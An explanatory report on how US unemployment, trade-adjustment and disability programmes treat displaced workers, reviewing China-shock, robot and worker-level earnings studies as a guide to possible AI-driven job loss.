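# Safety nets for AI job loss: what disability rolls and trade-shock studies predict

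## How the American safety net treats a worker who loses a job

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the work has gone, for example because the plant closed, the employer moved the work abroad or a machine took over the task. The United States has several programmes for such people rather than one, and Congress created them at different times to deal with unemployment, trade, disability, poverty and old age. Which ones a worker ends up using depends on age, health, savings, home state and previous occupation. Economists have spent decades studying what happened to workers who lost jobs to imports, robots and plant closures, and their findings are the main guide to what might happen if artificial intelligence (AI) displaced people in large numbers.

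Displacement is common even in ordinary years. In *Worker Displacement* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million people who were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025 from jobs they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again. Another 17.0 percent of the men and 14.3 percent of the women had left the labour force, according to the bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026).

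### What a laid-off worker of 55 can claim

Take a machine operator of 55 with a high-school diploma and a bad back, whose furniture factory has just closed.

A laid-off worker's first income is unemployment insurance (UI), a temporary benefit for people who lost a covered job. States run it under broad federal rules. To qualify, she needs enough recent earnings and must be able to work, available for work and actively searching, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026). The benefit replaces about half of previous wages, up to a cap, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Unemployment Insurance*. It averaged $480.62 a week in the year to March 2026, based on Department of Labor figures.

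How long unemployment benefits last depends on the worker's state. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but 16 pay for fewer, and the limit is 12 in Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Federal law adds weeks when statewide unemployment is high. No state met that condition in autumn 2026, and one factory closure will rarely raise a state's unemployment rate enough to meet it. About 40 percent of recipients use up all their weeks of benefits.

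Until 2022, a worker who lost her job might also have received Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), if the Department of Labor certified that trade had displaced her. TAA paid for training and re-employment services, and provided income support during training, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers*. A worker who lost her job to a machine, with no imports involved, did not qualify. The department has had no authority to certify new workers since 1 July 2022, but petitions kept arriving. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were pending, according to the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). Representative Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill from March 2026, would restore the programme.

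Disability insurance (SSDI) is the federal benefit for insured workers judged medically unable to do substantial work. It paid disabled workers an average of $1,630 a month in January 2026, according to the Social Security Administration's *2026 Cost-of-Living Adjustment (COLA) Fact Sheet*. Benefits will rise 3.6 percent in 2027, according to the agency's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026). The payments have no fixed end date before full retirement age, when a retirement benefit replaces them.

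Means-tested aid gives a worker who loses her job only limited help. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) pays one person up to $994 a month, but only if she is disabled, blind or at least 65 and has no more than $2,000 in countable assets. If her savings put her over that limit, she has to spend them down before she can qualify. Food assistance (SNAP) helps with groceries, and Medicaid in most states covers the medical bills of adults on very low incomes, but neither pays the rent.

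At 62 she can claim Social Security retirement benefits, but starting that early cuts her monthly payment by 30 percent for life. If she also takes a job, the Social Security Administration withholds $1 of benefits for every $2 she earns above $24,480 a year, a limit that rises to $25,560 in 2027 (Blake 2026, *Social Security rule change could take nearly $1000 away from some seniors*).

Her unemployment insurance runs out within about six months, but she is still about six years away from retirement benefits. If she finds no work in between, disability insurance is the only programme on the list that pays roughly enough to live on, and she can get it only if she proves that she cannot work.

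### How Social Security decides a disability claim

A worker must be insured for disability benefits before Social Security considers her medical condition. DB101, a benefits-advice site, explains in *Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI)* that an applicant of 31 or older must generally have worked five of the last ten years. She also needs a lifetime total of eight years of work at age 54, or eight and a half at 56, according to a table from the legal publisher Nolo. Under the recent-work test, someone who stops working at 55 has roughly five years before her coverage lapses, and a disability that begins after that does not qualify her for SSDI.

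Under the Social Security Administration's regulation *Evaluation of disability in general* (2025), an examiner then takes the claim through five steps in a fixed order and stops at the first one that settles it.

1. **Earnings.** If the applicant is doing "substantial gainful activity", which in 2026 means earning more than $1,690 a month, the claim fails, however ill the person is.
2. **Severity.** The impairment must significantly limit basic work activities. It must also have lasted a year, or be likely to last a year or end in death.
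3. **Listed conditions.** The agency keeps a list of impairments grave enough to qualify by themselves. An applicant who matches one wins, whatever their age or education.
4. **Past work.** For everyone else the examiner assesses "residual functional capacity", the most a person can still do, and compares it with the demands of their old job. An applicant who could still do that job loses.
5. **Other work.** The examiner weighs the same capacity together with age, education and work experience. An applicant who could adjust to some other job loses, and one who could not wins.

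The examiner considers whether suitable jobs exist somewhere in the national economy, regardless of whether anyone is hiring or how far the jobs are from the applicant's home. The past-work step is stricter, because the old job need not exist in significant numbers. The Supreme Court upheld that reading in *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003). The applicant in that case had operated an elevator until her employer eliminated the job, and she argued that hardly any such jobs remained.

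A plant closure can lead to disability insurance mostly through the earnings step. While the factory was open, the machine operator earned far more than $1,690 a month, so any claim would have failed immediately. The closure ended the wage that disqualified her, and although her spine is no worse, the examiner now has to consider the rest of her case.

The agency decides many of these cases at the fifth step, using the vocational grid, a set of tables that give a result based on age, education, skills and remaining capacity. It published the tables in 1979 to make decisions more consistent, according to Social Security Administration (2024) guidance. The results below, from the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*, are for a high-school graduate who can no longer do their old job, whose skills do not carry over to lighter work and whose schooling does not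 lead straight into a skilled job.

| Age | Can do only sedentary work | Can do light work |
|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50–54 | Disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 and over | Disabled | Disabled |

The tables are based on a count of about 200 unskilled occupations that a person can do sitting down, about 1,600 once light work is included and about 2,500 once medium work is added. The count comes partly from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an old Labor Department catalogue. Roughly 85 percent of the unskilled sedentary jobs are in machine trades and benchwork, largely in factories, which makes the count an awkward basis for judging people whose factories have closed. The agency has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on newer data but has no date for using it, as Government Executive reported in *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after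 agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025).

### The same bad back, two answers

Suppose a 45-year-old accountant has the same back problem as the operator. Both have stopped working, and their impairment is severe but doesn't match any on the agency's list. An examiner finds that each can still do light work, lifting 20 pounds occasionally and 10 pounds often.

The operator cannot return to her old job because it required lifting heavy timber, and her skill in running one kind of machine does not transfer to other work. She is 55 and has a high-school diploma, so the grid classifies her as disabled. If she had applied at 54 with the same scans and work history, it would have classified her as not disabled.

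The accountant's claim is denied at the past-work step, before the grid applies, because he did his old job sitting down and can still do so. If his claim did reach the grid, he would still be denied because he is under 50, even if he could do only sedentary work. Being ten years older, at 55, would not help him much either, since he would still not count as disabled if he could do accounting. The result would be the same if his employer had replaced him with software, because eligibility depends on what work he can do, not on whether anyone will hire him to do it.

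A laid-off worker has a better chance of qualifying for disability benefits with an impairment that the Social Security grid does not measure. The grid's tables are based on loss of physical strength, so they do not determine the result for a purely mental or sensory impairment, and an examiner has to judge the case individually. Examiners also judge individually the cases of people who cannot do even a full range of sedentary work. The agency rewrote its instructions on that group in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026).

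The role of age in Social Security disability decisions is disputed. Mark Warshawsky, a former Social Security official, has objected that the rules treat middle-aged workers as unable to adjust to new kinds of jobs, as Nextgov reported in *SSA abandons planned disability program overhaul expected to cut benefits for thousands* (2025). The Trump administration spent much of 2025 drafting a regulation that would have removed age almost entirely from these decisions, reasoning that a disabled miner could find a desk job or drive for Uber. Disability advocates answered that rural areas have few desk jobs and that employers discriminate by age. ProPublica reported that the change could have denied benefits to at least 830,000 people, mostly older blue-collar workers. Officials told advocates in November 2025 that they had dropped it. The White House told Axios that it had seen no such proposal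 (*Social Security not planning major disability overhaul amid criticism*, 2025).

Both sides make factual claims about whether people in their fifties who lose manual work actually move into other jobs. Evidence on displaced workers can test those claims.

### What the benefit rewards

Unemployment insurance pays more per month than disability insurance, about $2,080 against $1,630 on the averages above. But 26 weeks of unemployment benefits come to about $12,500, while twelve years of the average disability benefit, from 55 to full retirement age at 67, come to about $235,000 before cost-of-living increases. Disability recipients also get Medicare, the federal health insurance that most Americans get at 65, two years after their payments begin. For someone who lost health insurance along with the job, that may matter as much as the cash. Disability benefits aren't reduced for claiming early,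 so even at 62 they are worth much more than early retirement benefits.

To qualify for disability benefits, a worker must stay out of substantial work. A claim fails at the first step if the applicant earns more than the limit of $1,690 a month. After an award, a recipient can earn any amount and keep the full benefit for nine trial months within a rolling five-year period. A month counts as one of the nine once earnings pass $1,210, according to the Social Security Administration's *Earnings trigger a trial work period*. After the trial months, people who earn more than the limit lose their eligibility in most cases, says AARP, the membership organisation for older Americans.

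If the operator wins her claim, uses up her trial months and takes a part-time job at $1,600 a month, the average benefit brings her monthly income to $3,230. If her pay then rises to $1,700, she loses the benefit and would have to earn nearly twice her new pay to get back to where she was. Medicare usually continues for several years, and she can ask to restart payments within five years if the same condition stops her working again. She would still be risking a large loss of income for a job that might not last.

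Workers who claim disability benefits after losing a job need not be faking an illness. Many people work with bad backs while they have a job and stop when they lose it. Researchers have long disputed how many of them would have found other work without the benefit.

### The China shock and the question for AI

Much of the evidence comes from the China shock, the rapid growth of Chinese imports from the 1990s to about 2010 and the job losses it caused in competing industries. China had opened itself to foreign investment and moved vast numbers of people from farms into export factories. In 2000 Congress voted to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and in December 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. American manufacturing employed about 17 million people in 2000 and fewer than 12 million in 2010. Automation and the recession of 2008–09 also contributed to that fall, and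 economists still disagree about how much each factor mattered. The shock is useful for research because its effects varied so much from place to place. Much of it fell on the furniture, clothing, toy and electronics industries, which were clustered in particular towns, many of them in the South and Midwest, while other places were barely affected.

Deaths of despair were rising in the same years. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton coined the phrase for deaths from drug poisoning, alcohol-related disease and suicide. The phrase implies that despair caused these deaths, but a death certificate records only the medical cause, so any link to lost jobs has to be shown separately.

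No single set of records can show where workers displaced by AI would go and which benefits would change that. Researchers can compare towns to measure what a shock did to a whole place, including people who never worked in the affected factory, but they cannot tell from this whether a new disability recipient lost a job there or merely stayed when healthier neighbours moved away. Payroll records track one worker for years but contain little about health. Benefit files show who applied and on what grounds, but not what those people would have done without the benefit. To learn that, researchers look for chance differences in how applications are handled, such as two similar applicants being assigned to a strict official and a lenient one.

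## Comparing places: import competition, robots and benefit payments

National job totals for the years of the China shock also reflect a technology boom, two recessions and a long decline in factory work. To separate out the effect of imports, *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compares jobs, wages and benefit payments from 1990 to 2007 in places that were more and less exposed to the shock. It divides the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most residents both live and work.

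### Measuring a town's exposure to imports

A Chinese sofa can end up in a shop anywhere in the country, so it makes little sense to ask how many Chinese sofas a town receives. What matters is how many of its people make sofas. Autor and colleagues therefore used a shift-share design, which predicts each place's shock from national changes in each industry and the place's earlier mix of industries. In symbols, their measure is:

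exposure of place *i* = Σⱼ (Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ) × (ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ)

Here Lᵢⱼ / Lᵢ is the share of place *i*'s workers employed in industry *j* at the start of the period. ΔMⱼ / Lⱼ is the growth of US imports from China in that industry, divided by the number of Americans working in it. Σ means the products are summed over all industries, 397 of which were in manufacturing.

Two invented towns, Millbrook and Fairview, each have a fifth of their workers in factories. In Millbrook, 10 percent of workers make furniture and 10 percent process food. In Fairview, 1 percent make furniture and 19 percent process food. If Chinese imports grow by $20,000 for every American furniture worker and by $500 for every American food-processing worker, Millbrook's exposure is 0.10 × $20,000 + 0.10 × $500, or $2,050 per worker. That is about seven times Fairview's exposure, which is 0.01 × $20,000 + 0.19 × $500, or $295 per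 worker.

The real data look much the same. The share of factory jobs explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure to imports. Autor and colleagues held that share constant, so they were mostly comparing places with different kinds of factories. Between 2000 and 2007, exposure grew at a ten-year rate of $7,320 per worker in San Jose and $4,990 in Providence, compared with $590 in Orlando.

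### Why sales to Germany and Japan matter

American imports can rise for reasons unrelated to Chinese factories. If Americans want more phones, imports and employment at American phone makers both grow, so the imports seem not to hurt jobs. To avoid this problem, the researchers needed an instrument, a variable that affects local jobs only through imports.

The researchers used the growth of Chinese exports, industry by industry, to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese factories became cheaper and better, their sales would rise in both Denmark and the United States, whereas a surge in American demand would not raise their sales in Denmark. The review *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) describes this as a way to isolate the part of import growth that comes from China. The researchers combined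 the export figures with each zone's industry mix from ten years earlier, in case employers had already begun to adjust to the competition they expected. They used this combined measure as an instrument to predict each zone's exposure, then related changes in jobs to the predicted part alone.

Without the correction, an extra $1,000 of exposure per worker is associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people who have factory jobs. With it, the fall is 0.60 points.

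The instrument has two weaknesses. Demand may move together across rich countries, which would make the damage look smaller than it was, and the estimate did rise to 0.68 when the researchers dropped computers from the data. Factories in all rich countries may also have weakened for a shared reason, such as automation, and let Chinese goods in. That would make imports look more harmful than they were. Autor and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, though they point to China's own productivity growth of 8 percent a year. They also checked the 1970s and 1980s, before the imports came, and found no consistent sign that the zones later exposed to China were already losing factory jobs faster than others.

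### Jobs lost and disability claims gained

From 2000 to 2007, zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure differed by roughly $1,000 per worker. Each additional $1,000 per worker lowered the share of working-age people in employment by 0.77 percentage points. The share fell by 1.11 points among people with no education beyond high school and by 0.42 points among those with at least some college.

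Most of the people left without jobs stopped looking for work. Unemployment rose by 0.22 percentage points, while the share of people outside the labour force rose by 0.55 points, nearly three-quarters of the total rise in the share without jobs. Among people aged 50 to 64, that proportion was 84 percent. The researchers found no clear sign that people moved away, although their population estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. Employment outside manufacturing fell slightly, so other local employers did not make up for the lost jobs. Weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.76 percent.

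The share of working-age adults receiving disability insurance rose by 0.076 percentage points. Dividing that by the 0.77-point fall in employment gives 9.9 percent, which Autor and colleagues describe as the share of people losing employment who obtain disability benefits. Their data cannot quite support that wording, because the study estimated the two changes separately across exposed zones and did not track individual workers. Some of the new recipients may never have worked in a factory. A shop assistant with arthritis, whose store closed a year after the mill did, would also count towards the ratio.

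The ratio is also imprecise. The disability estimate has a standard error of 0.028, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.13 points. Even if the employment figure were exactly right, the ratio could be anywhere from 3 to 17 percent.

Imports also explain only a modest part of the growth in the disability rolls. The share of working-age adults on disability insurance rose from 1.86 percent in 1990 to 3.57 percent in 2007, an increase of 1.71 points. Average import exposure rose by about $2,980 per worker in those years. At 0.076 points per $1,000, that would account for 0.23 points of the increase. This estimate assumes that the effect found by comparing places also holds for the nation as a whole.

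### Where the extra benefit money went

Autor and colleagues also measured how annual government payments changed. The figures below are for each $1,000 of import exposure per worker.

| Programme | Extra payments per resident | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | $18.27 | $11.84 |
| Social Security retirement | $10.00 | $5.45 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 | $2.21 |
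| SSI, cash welfare and food assistance | $7.20 | $2.35 |
| Education and training aid | $3.71 | $1.44 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 | $2.26 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 | $0.17 |
| **All payments, including others not listed** | **$57.73** | **$18.41** |

Disability insurance paid out about 36 times as much extra money as Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the program meant specifically for workers who lose their jobs to imports. TAA grew fastest in percentage terms, but only from about 60 cents a year per resident in 1990 to about $2 in 2007. Medical benefits are the largest item in the table but one of the least certain, with a standard error nearly two-thirds the size of the estimate, while the disability estimate is much more precise.

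The method captures lasting benefits better than short-term ones because it compares annual payments only at the start and end of each period. A worker who was laid off in 2003 and drew unemployment benefits for six months no longer appeared in the 2007 figures, but one who won a disability award in 2004 was probably still receiving it. The $3.42 figure may therefore understate how much unemployment insurance did in the first months after a closure.

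Extra benefit payments replaced about 16 cents of each dollar of lost pay. The same $1,000 of exposure cut wage and salary income by $549 a year per working-age adult, while the benefit figures are per resident, including children and pensioners. Working-age adults were about 64 percent of the population, so the loss was roughly $351 per resident, compared with $57.73 in extra payments. Without medical benefits, which mostly go to doctors and hospitals, the payments replaced about 11 cents of each lost dollar. Disability insurance alone replaced a little over 2 cents and unemployment benefits 1 cent.

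These are averages over whole communities. Disability benefits might have replaced a large part of a low-wage worker's lost pay, while a neighbour who lost the same job and claimed no benefits would have had none of it replaced.

### Nine years after the imports levelled off

The first study ended in 2007, when imports were still rising, so the exposed towns may have needed more time to recover. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, extended the comparison to 2019. China's share of US manufacturing imports had barely changed since 2010, which gave exposed places nine years to recover.

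The exposed zones had not recovered by 2019. The follow-up measures exposure as the growth of Chinese goods' share of the US market, in percentage points, so its estimates cannot be compared directly with those per $1,000. For each extra point of exposure, the ratio of jobs to working-age residents was 1.74 points lower in 2019 than it would otherwise have been. A zone at the 75th percentile of exposure therefore lost about 1.1 points more than one at the 25th. Household surveys show a smaller loss, 1.23 points for each point of exposure, but it also had not faded by the late 2010s.

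The effects of exposure depended heavily on how educated a zone's residents were. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5 percent of zones. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory had a factory job and 16 percent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 17 and 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary. Across the country, exposed zones with few graduates lost jobs both in and outside manufacturing, and their residents did not move away. In exposed zones with many graduates, people left, and the employment rate of those who remained eventually rose.

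By 2019 each point of exposure had added $257 a year per resident to government payments. Social Security and Medicare accounted for $201 of that, or 78 percent. This category combines retirement benefits, disability insurance and Medicare, so it can't be used to update the 9.9 percent figure. People under retirement age can generally get these benefits only by leaving work or proving that they cannot work, and Autor and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why employment stayed low. Comparing places cannot show whether the benefits kept people out of work or supported people who would have been out of work anyway.

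The two studies found different effects on means-tested aid. In the first, SSI, cash welfare and food assistance together rose by a clearly measurable $7.20 per resident. In the second, income assistance and Medicaid hardly changed, and some of the estimates were negative. The follow-up does not explain the difference, and no single cause can be isolated because the years, the measure of exposure and some of the control variables all changed at once.

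A few explanations seem plausible. Congress put time limits on cash welfare in 1996, so people who lost work in the 2000s had a much smaller programme to turn to than those who lost work in the early 1990s. Food assistance grew everywhere after the 2008 recession, which could have hidden differences between exposed places and others. After 2014, access to Medicaid depended heavily on whether a state had chosen to expand it, and many exposed zones are in southern states that had not. Means-tested aid may also have fallen over time, because SSI and food assistance shrink as other income grows, and people gain a new income when they qualify for disability insurance or reach 62. None of these explanations has been tested against the two sets of results, so it is safer to conclude that means-tested aid was at best a small part of the response in both.

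Feler and Senses (2017) found that house values and property tax revenue also fell in zones more exposed to Chinese imports. American towns and school districts depend heavily on property tax, so a plant closure can shrink their budgets for schools and policing just as more residents need help. Federal benefits did not replace the lost revenue because they go to individuals.

### Robots

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) applied the same design to industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs*. The shift is the number of robots added per thousand workers in each industry, and the share is again the local mix of industries. They used robot adoption in European countries as an instrument, for the same reason Autor and colleagues used Chinese exports to Denmark.

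Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, so the estimated total effect on the employment rate for those years is also roughly 0.2 points. The 2013 China study implies that the employment rate fell by about 1.1 points from 1990 to 2007 because of Chinese imports. This comparison somewhat understates the relative effect of robots, because the robot estimate subtracts the gains that other places made from cheaper goods and the China estimate does not.

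Imports and automation mostly affect different places. Autor and colleagues report a very low correlation between a zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its exposure to automation. In the 2013 study, zones with more routine jobs, which are the easiest to automate, also lost more factory work, but controlling for the share of routine jobs hardly changed the estimated effect of imports.

Later work suggests that the results depend on where robots are introduced. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs in Germany, but business services added enough jobs to leave total local employment unchanged. In the United States, Charles and co-authors (2019) studied the decline of manufacturing from all causes together and found that zones that lost more factory jobs after 2000 still had lower employment rates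 and wages in 2017. This resembles the China result and suggests that the cause of the job losses may matter less than how concentrated they are.

### The dispute over the size of the China shock

*You Autor Know* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, collects the arguments against these estimates. Its main objection is that people quote comparisons between places as if they were national totals.

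Millbrook's exposure was $1,755 per worker higher than Fairview's, so the 2013 estimate implies that Millbrook's employment rate fell 1.35 points relative to Fairview's. The estimate would be the same whether Millbrook lost 1.35 points and Fairview nothing, or Millbrook lost only 0.35 while cheap Chinese parts helped Fairview gain a point.

Autor and colleagues scaled their estimate up to a national loss of 1.53 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007. They acknowledged that this rested on an assumption, which they defended by pointing to the trade deficit. China sold far more to the United States than it bought, so export industries could not have made up for the losses. In 2021 they accepted that the method identifies relative effects. Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, an essay by the China-shock researchers, still gives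 a national loss of 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs from 2000 to 2007. AEI is right that comparing places cannot by itself establish a national number. This objection does much less to weaken the finding that exposed places fell behind others and drew more disability benefits.

A second group of objections concerns the size of the local effect. According to AEI, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel cut the estimated loss of factory jobs by 55 percent when they improved the method. Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value China added to each product, which roughly halved the job gap between a typical zone and a more exposed one. De Chaisemartin and Lei produced three imprecise estimates, two of them positive. By contrast, Autor and colleagues, writing with two co-authors in 2016, used a different measure of exposure and got local effects nearly three times as large.

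Most of the re-estimates still show exposed places losing factory jobs. A 55 percent cut would reduce the estimated fall in factory employment from 0.60 points per $1,000 to about 0.27, which would still matter in a furniture town. The effect on the 9.9 percent ratio is unclear because these critics recalculated the job losses but not the disability estimate, which would have to shrink in proportion for the ratio to stay the same.

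A simple count of imports misses the benefit of cheaper parts. Wang and co-authors (2018) found that Chinese inputs such as computers and office equipment helped employers outside manufacturing so much that total employment rose in exposed zones. Autor and colleagues (2013) had earlier subtracted imported inputs from their measure. The estimated loss of factory jobs shrank from 0.60 to 0.49 points and the rise in benefit payments remained, but the fall in household wages was no longer statistically significant. Supply chains can also spread the harm. A furniture factory that closes stops buying lumber, screws and glue, and Acemoglu and co-authors (2016) found job losses among such suppliers.

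Exports may also have helped, but the two sides read the same research differently. AEI cites Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) as evidence that exports to China made up for much or all of the loss. Autor and colleagues report that Feenstra and co-authors found no effect from exports to China, and a positive effect only from total American exports.

AEI also suggests that without China, Vietnam might have sold the same goods or American factories might have automated sooner. The share of working-age people in manufacturing fell by 1.9 percent a year from 1969 to 1999 and by 2.0 percent a year from 1999 to 2019, which does not look like a sudden break. Autor and colleagues answer that the China shock was unusually fast and unusually concentrated in a few places. Both points can be right, because a furniture town might have lost its factories eventually, but a slow decline would have let more of its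 workers reach retirement first.

Another problem is that two furniture towns in different states are not really independent pieces of evidence, because they share whatever else happens to the furniture industry. Autor and colleagues allowed for similarities only within states. Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, show that this can make estimates look more certain than they are, and they propose wider margins of error. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2018), in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, explain that the method works only if there are many separate industry shocks and none dominates. Autor and colleagues reply that their basic conclusions about local employment hold up under the newer methods. That is easier to accept for factory jobs, where the 2013 estimate is six times its standard error, than for disability receipt, where it is 2.7 times and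 a confidence interval about 40 percent wider would include zero.

*The China Shock Revisited* (Bloom, Handley and colleagues, 2024) challenges earlier studies using confidential Census Bureau records of individual workplaces. It also finds that imports destroyed factory jobs, but that new service jobs made up for them on average between 1997 and 2007. About 40 percent of the lost factory jobs came from workplaces that stayed open and changed their main business, for example from making a product to designing or distributing it. Some of those jobs still existed but were now counted as service jobs because the site had been reclassified. The gains went mostly to big cities and the West Coast. In the parts of the South and Midwest with many factories and few graduates, new service jobs barely made up for the losses.

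Bloom and colleagues trace the disagreement to three choices: which system of industry codes to use, how to scale imports, and whether to start the comparison in 2000. They say none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong, so the finding that service jobs did not offset the losses is more fragile than it first appeared. Autor and colleagues still did not find the extra service jobs in their 2021 data, but they found the same divide between places with many graduates and places with few.

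More recent evidence narrows the disagreement between the two camps. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered after 2010, but the share of residents with a job stayed low because the population grew faster. According to Equitable Growth, it took until 2013 for new jobs outside manufacturing to fully replace the lost factory jobs. Very few former factory workers moved into the new jobs. Autor and colleagues attribute the recovery almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs.

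## Following workers: earnings, job changes and exit from work

If Millbrook loses 100 furniture jobs and later gains 120 in clinics, schools and restaurants, the town's job count has recovered, but the laid-off furniture workers may still be unemployed or earning less. Researchers need records that track the same people from year to year to find out. For the United States, the two main sources are Social Security earnings files and the payroll records that states keep to run unemployment insurance.

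### What imports cost a factory worker over 16 years

*Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used the Social Security records of a random 1 percent of American workers. Its main sample was 508,129 people born between 1943 and 1970 who had worked steadily from 1988 to 1991. The study grouped people by their industry in 1991 and added up each person's earnings from all employers from 1992 to 2007. A sock maker who became a truck driver in 1998 was therefore still counted as a sock maker. Without that rule, the study would have compared only the people who stayed in each industry.

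The study compares people of similar age, pay, job tenure and employer size who worked in different industries within the same broad branch of manufacturing. Like the study of commuting zones, it uses Chinese exports to eight other rich countries as the instrument.

Chinese imports grew by 0.6 percent of the 1991 US market in an industry at the 25th percentile of exposure, and by 7.3 percent in one at the 75th. Over the 16 years, a worker who started in the more exposed industry earned less in total than one who started in the less exposed industry, and the difference was 46 percent of one year's initial pay. For someone who had earned $40,000 a year, that is about $18,400. To check whether workers in these industries were already earning less before most of the imports came, the researchers ran the same comparison for 1976 to 1991. The estimate was less than a tenth as large and statistically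 indistinguishable from zero.

Between 1994 and 2007, starting in a more exposed industry cost a manufacturing worker about 40 percent of a year's pay, and living in a more exposed commuting zone separately cost another 20 percent.

Few people spent whole years without work. The time lost that way came to only about two weeks over the 16 years, and that estimate could be due to chance. Most of the loss came from lower earnings in years when people worked. The files do not record hours, so it is unclear whether hourly pay fell or people worked fewer weeks.

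Disability insurance replaced little of the lost earnings. The worker in the more exposed industry spent an extra half month with disability benefits as the main source of income and was 0.6 percentage points more likely to ever receive them. The average for manufacturing workers was about five months with disability benefits as the main source of income. Overall, benefits replaced only about 5 percent of the lost earnings, but in years when someone drew disability insurance, it paid about 47 percent of their former earnings.

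These results cover only workers with steady work histories. When Autor and colleagues added people with patchier histories, the effect on time spent mainly on disability benefits became 2.6 times as large. These people were more likely to stop working after a trade shock, so more of them could claim benefits.

### Why better-paid workers recovered

The average loss was 46 percent, but losses varied widely by pay level. Among workers in the lowest-paid third for their age, the more exposed lost about 1.2 years of initial pay. The loss was about half as large in the middle third and close to zero in the highest-paid third.

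All three groups lost similar shares of their pay at their original employers, and the highest-paid workers lost more years of employment there than the others. But the highest-paid later made up about a quarter of their lost pay at other manufacturers and most of the rest outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid workers mostly moved to other factories, which often faced rising imports too, and recovered none of their lost pay. Autor and colleagues suggest that these workers may have stayed in manufacturing because even a shrinking factory wage was more than they could earn elsewhere.

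Exposure to imports also made low-paid workers more likely to leave during a mass layoff, while high-paid workers tended to leave before one, presumably often by choice and with another job in hand. The high-paid workers' advantage depended on employers in other industries being willing to hire them, and the study does not show whether white-collar workers displaced by AI would have the same option.

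Workers who had been with their employer for less than five years lost almost nine times as much, relative to their pay, as those who had been there longer. Age made little difference, but the older group was only 36 to 49 in 1992, so nobody in the sample was close to retirement when imports began to rise.

### The factory workers in places that recovered

*Places versus people*, the 2025 study that found a late recovery in local job numbers, links payroll records to census and tax data for 2000 to 2019. The figures here compare a commuting zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with a zone of average exposure. By 2019, for every 100 working-age residents in 2000, the more exposed zone had lost 1.4 factory jobs and gained 3.5 other jobs relative to the average zone.

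Workers moving from local factories to other local jobs accounted for only 0.2 of the 3.5 new jobs, or about 6 percent. More than half of the gains were in health and education. After subtracting the factory losses, women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net increase and college graduates for more than 95 percent. About 62 percent of the net increase was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

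The decline in factory jobs also came partly from reduced hiring. By 2019, more than half of the decline came from young people who would once have gone into factory work but no longer did. A factory can shrink a great deal without many layoffs if it stops hiring and lets its older workers retire.

Autor and colleagues then followed the people who held factory jobs in 2000. By 2010 their employment rate in exposed zones had fallen about 1 percentage point further than elsewhere. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but their jobs had changed:

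| Where the 2000 factory workers were in 2019 | Difference in an exposed zone, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing, same commuting zone | −1.19 |
| Any job in another commuting zone | −1.63 |
| Other work, same commuting zone | +2.49 |

These add up to an employment rate about a third of a percentage point lower. The researchers call the falls in employment permanent, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The shift in the kind of work is much clearer. Exposed workers were more likely to leave manufacturing for another job nearby and less likely to move away, although economists had long assumed that people escape a local slump by moving.

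The new jobs were often worse. Factory workers who started in the lowest-paid or middle third of American earners became less likely to reach the top third. This was true even of middle-third workers who stayed in manufacturing in the same zone. People who started in the top third lost ground in the first decade and then regained nearly all of it. The 2014 study found the same divide using different records, different years and a different measure of exposure.

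### How many people really left work

Records of individuals suggest that most factory workers kept working, but at lower pay. The comparison of places had suggested a mass exit from the workforce, because most of the people left without jobs had stopped looking for work.

Part of the difference is that a commuting zone's employment rate also covers people who never worked in a factory. In *Places versus people*, most of the extra exits from work were from jobs outside factories. Autor and colleagues attribute this to immigrants returning to their home countries, which takes them off American payrolls but doesn't add to the number of jobless people in the United States.

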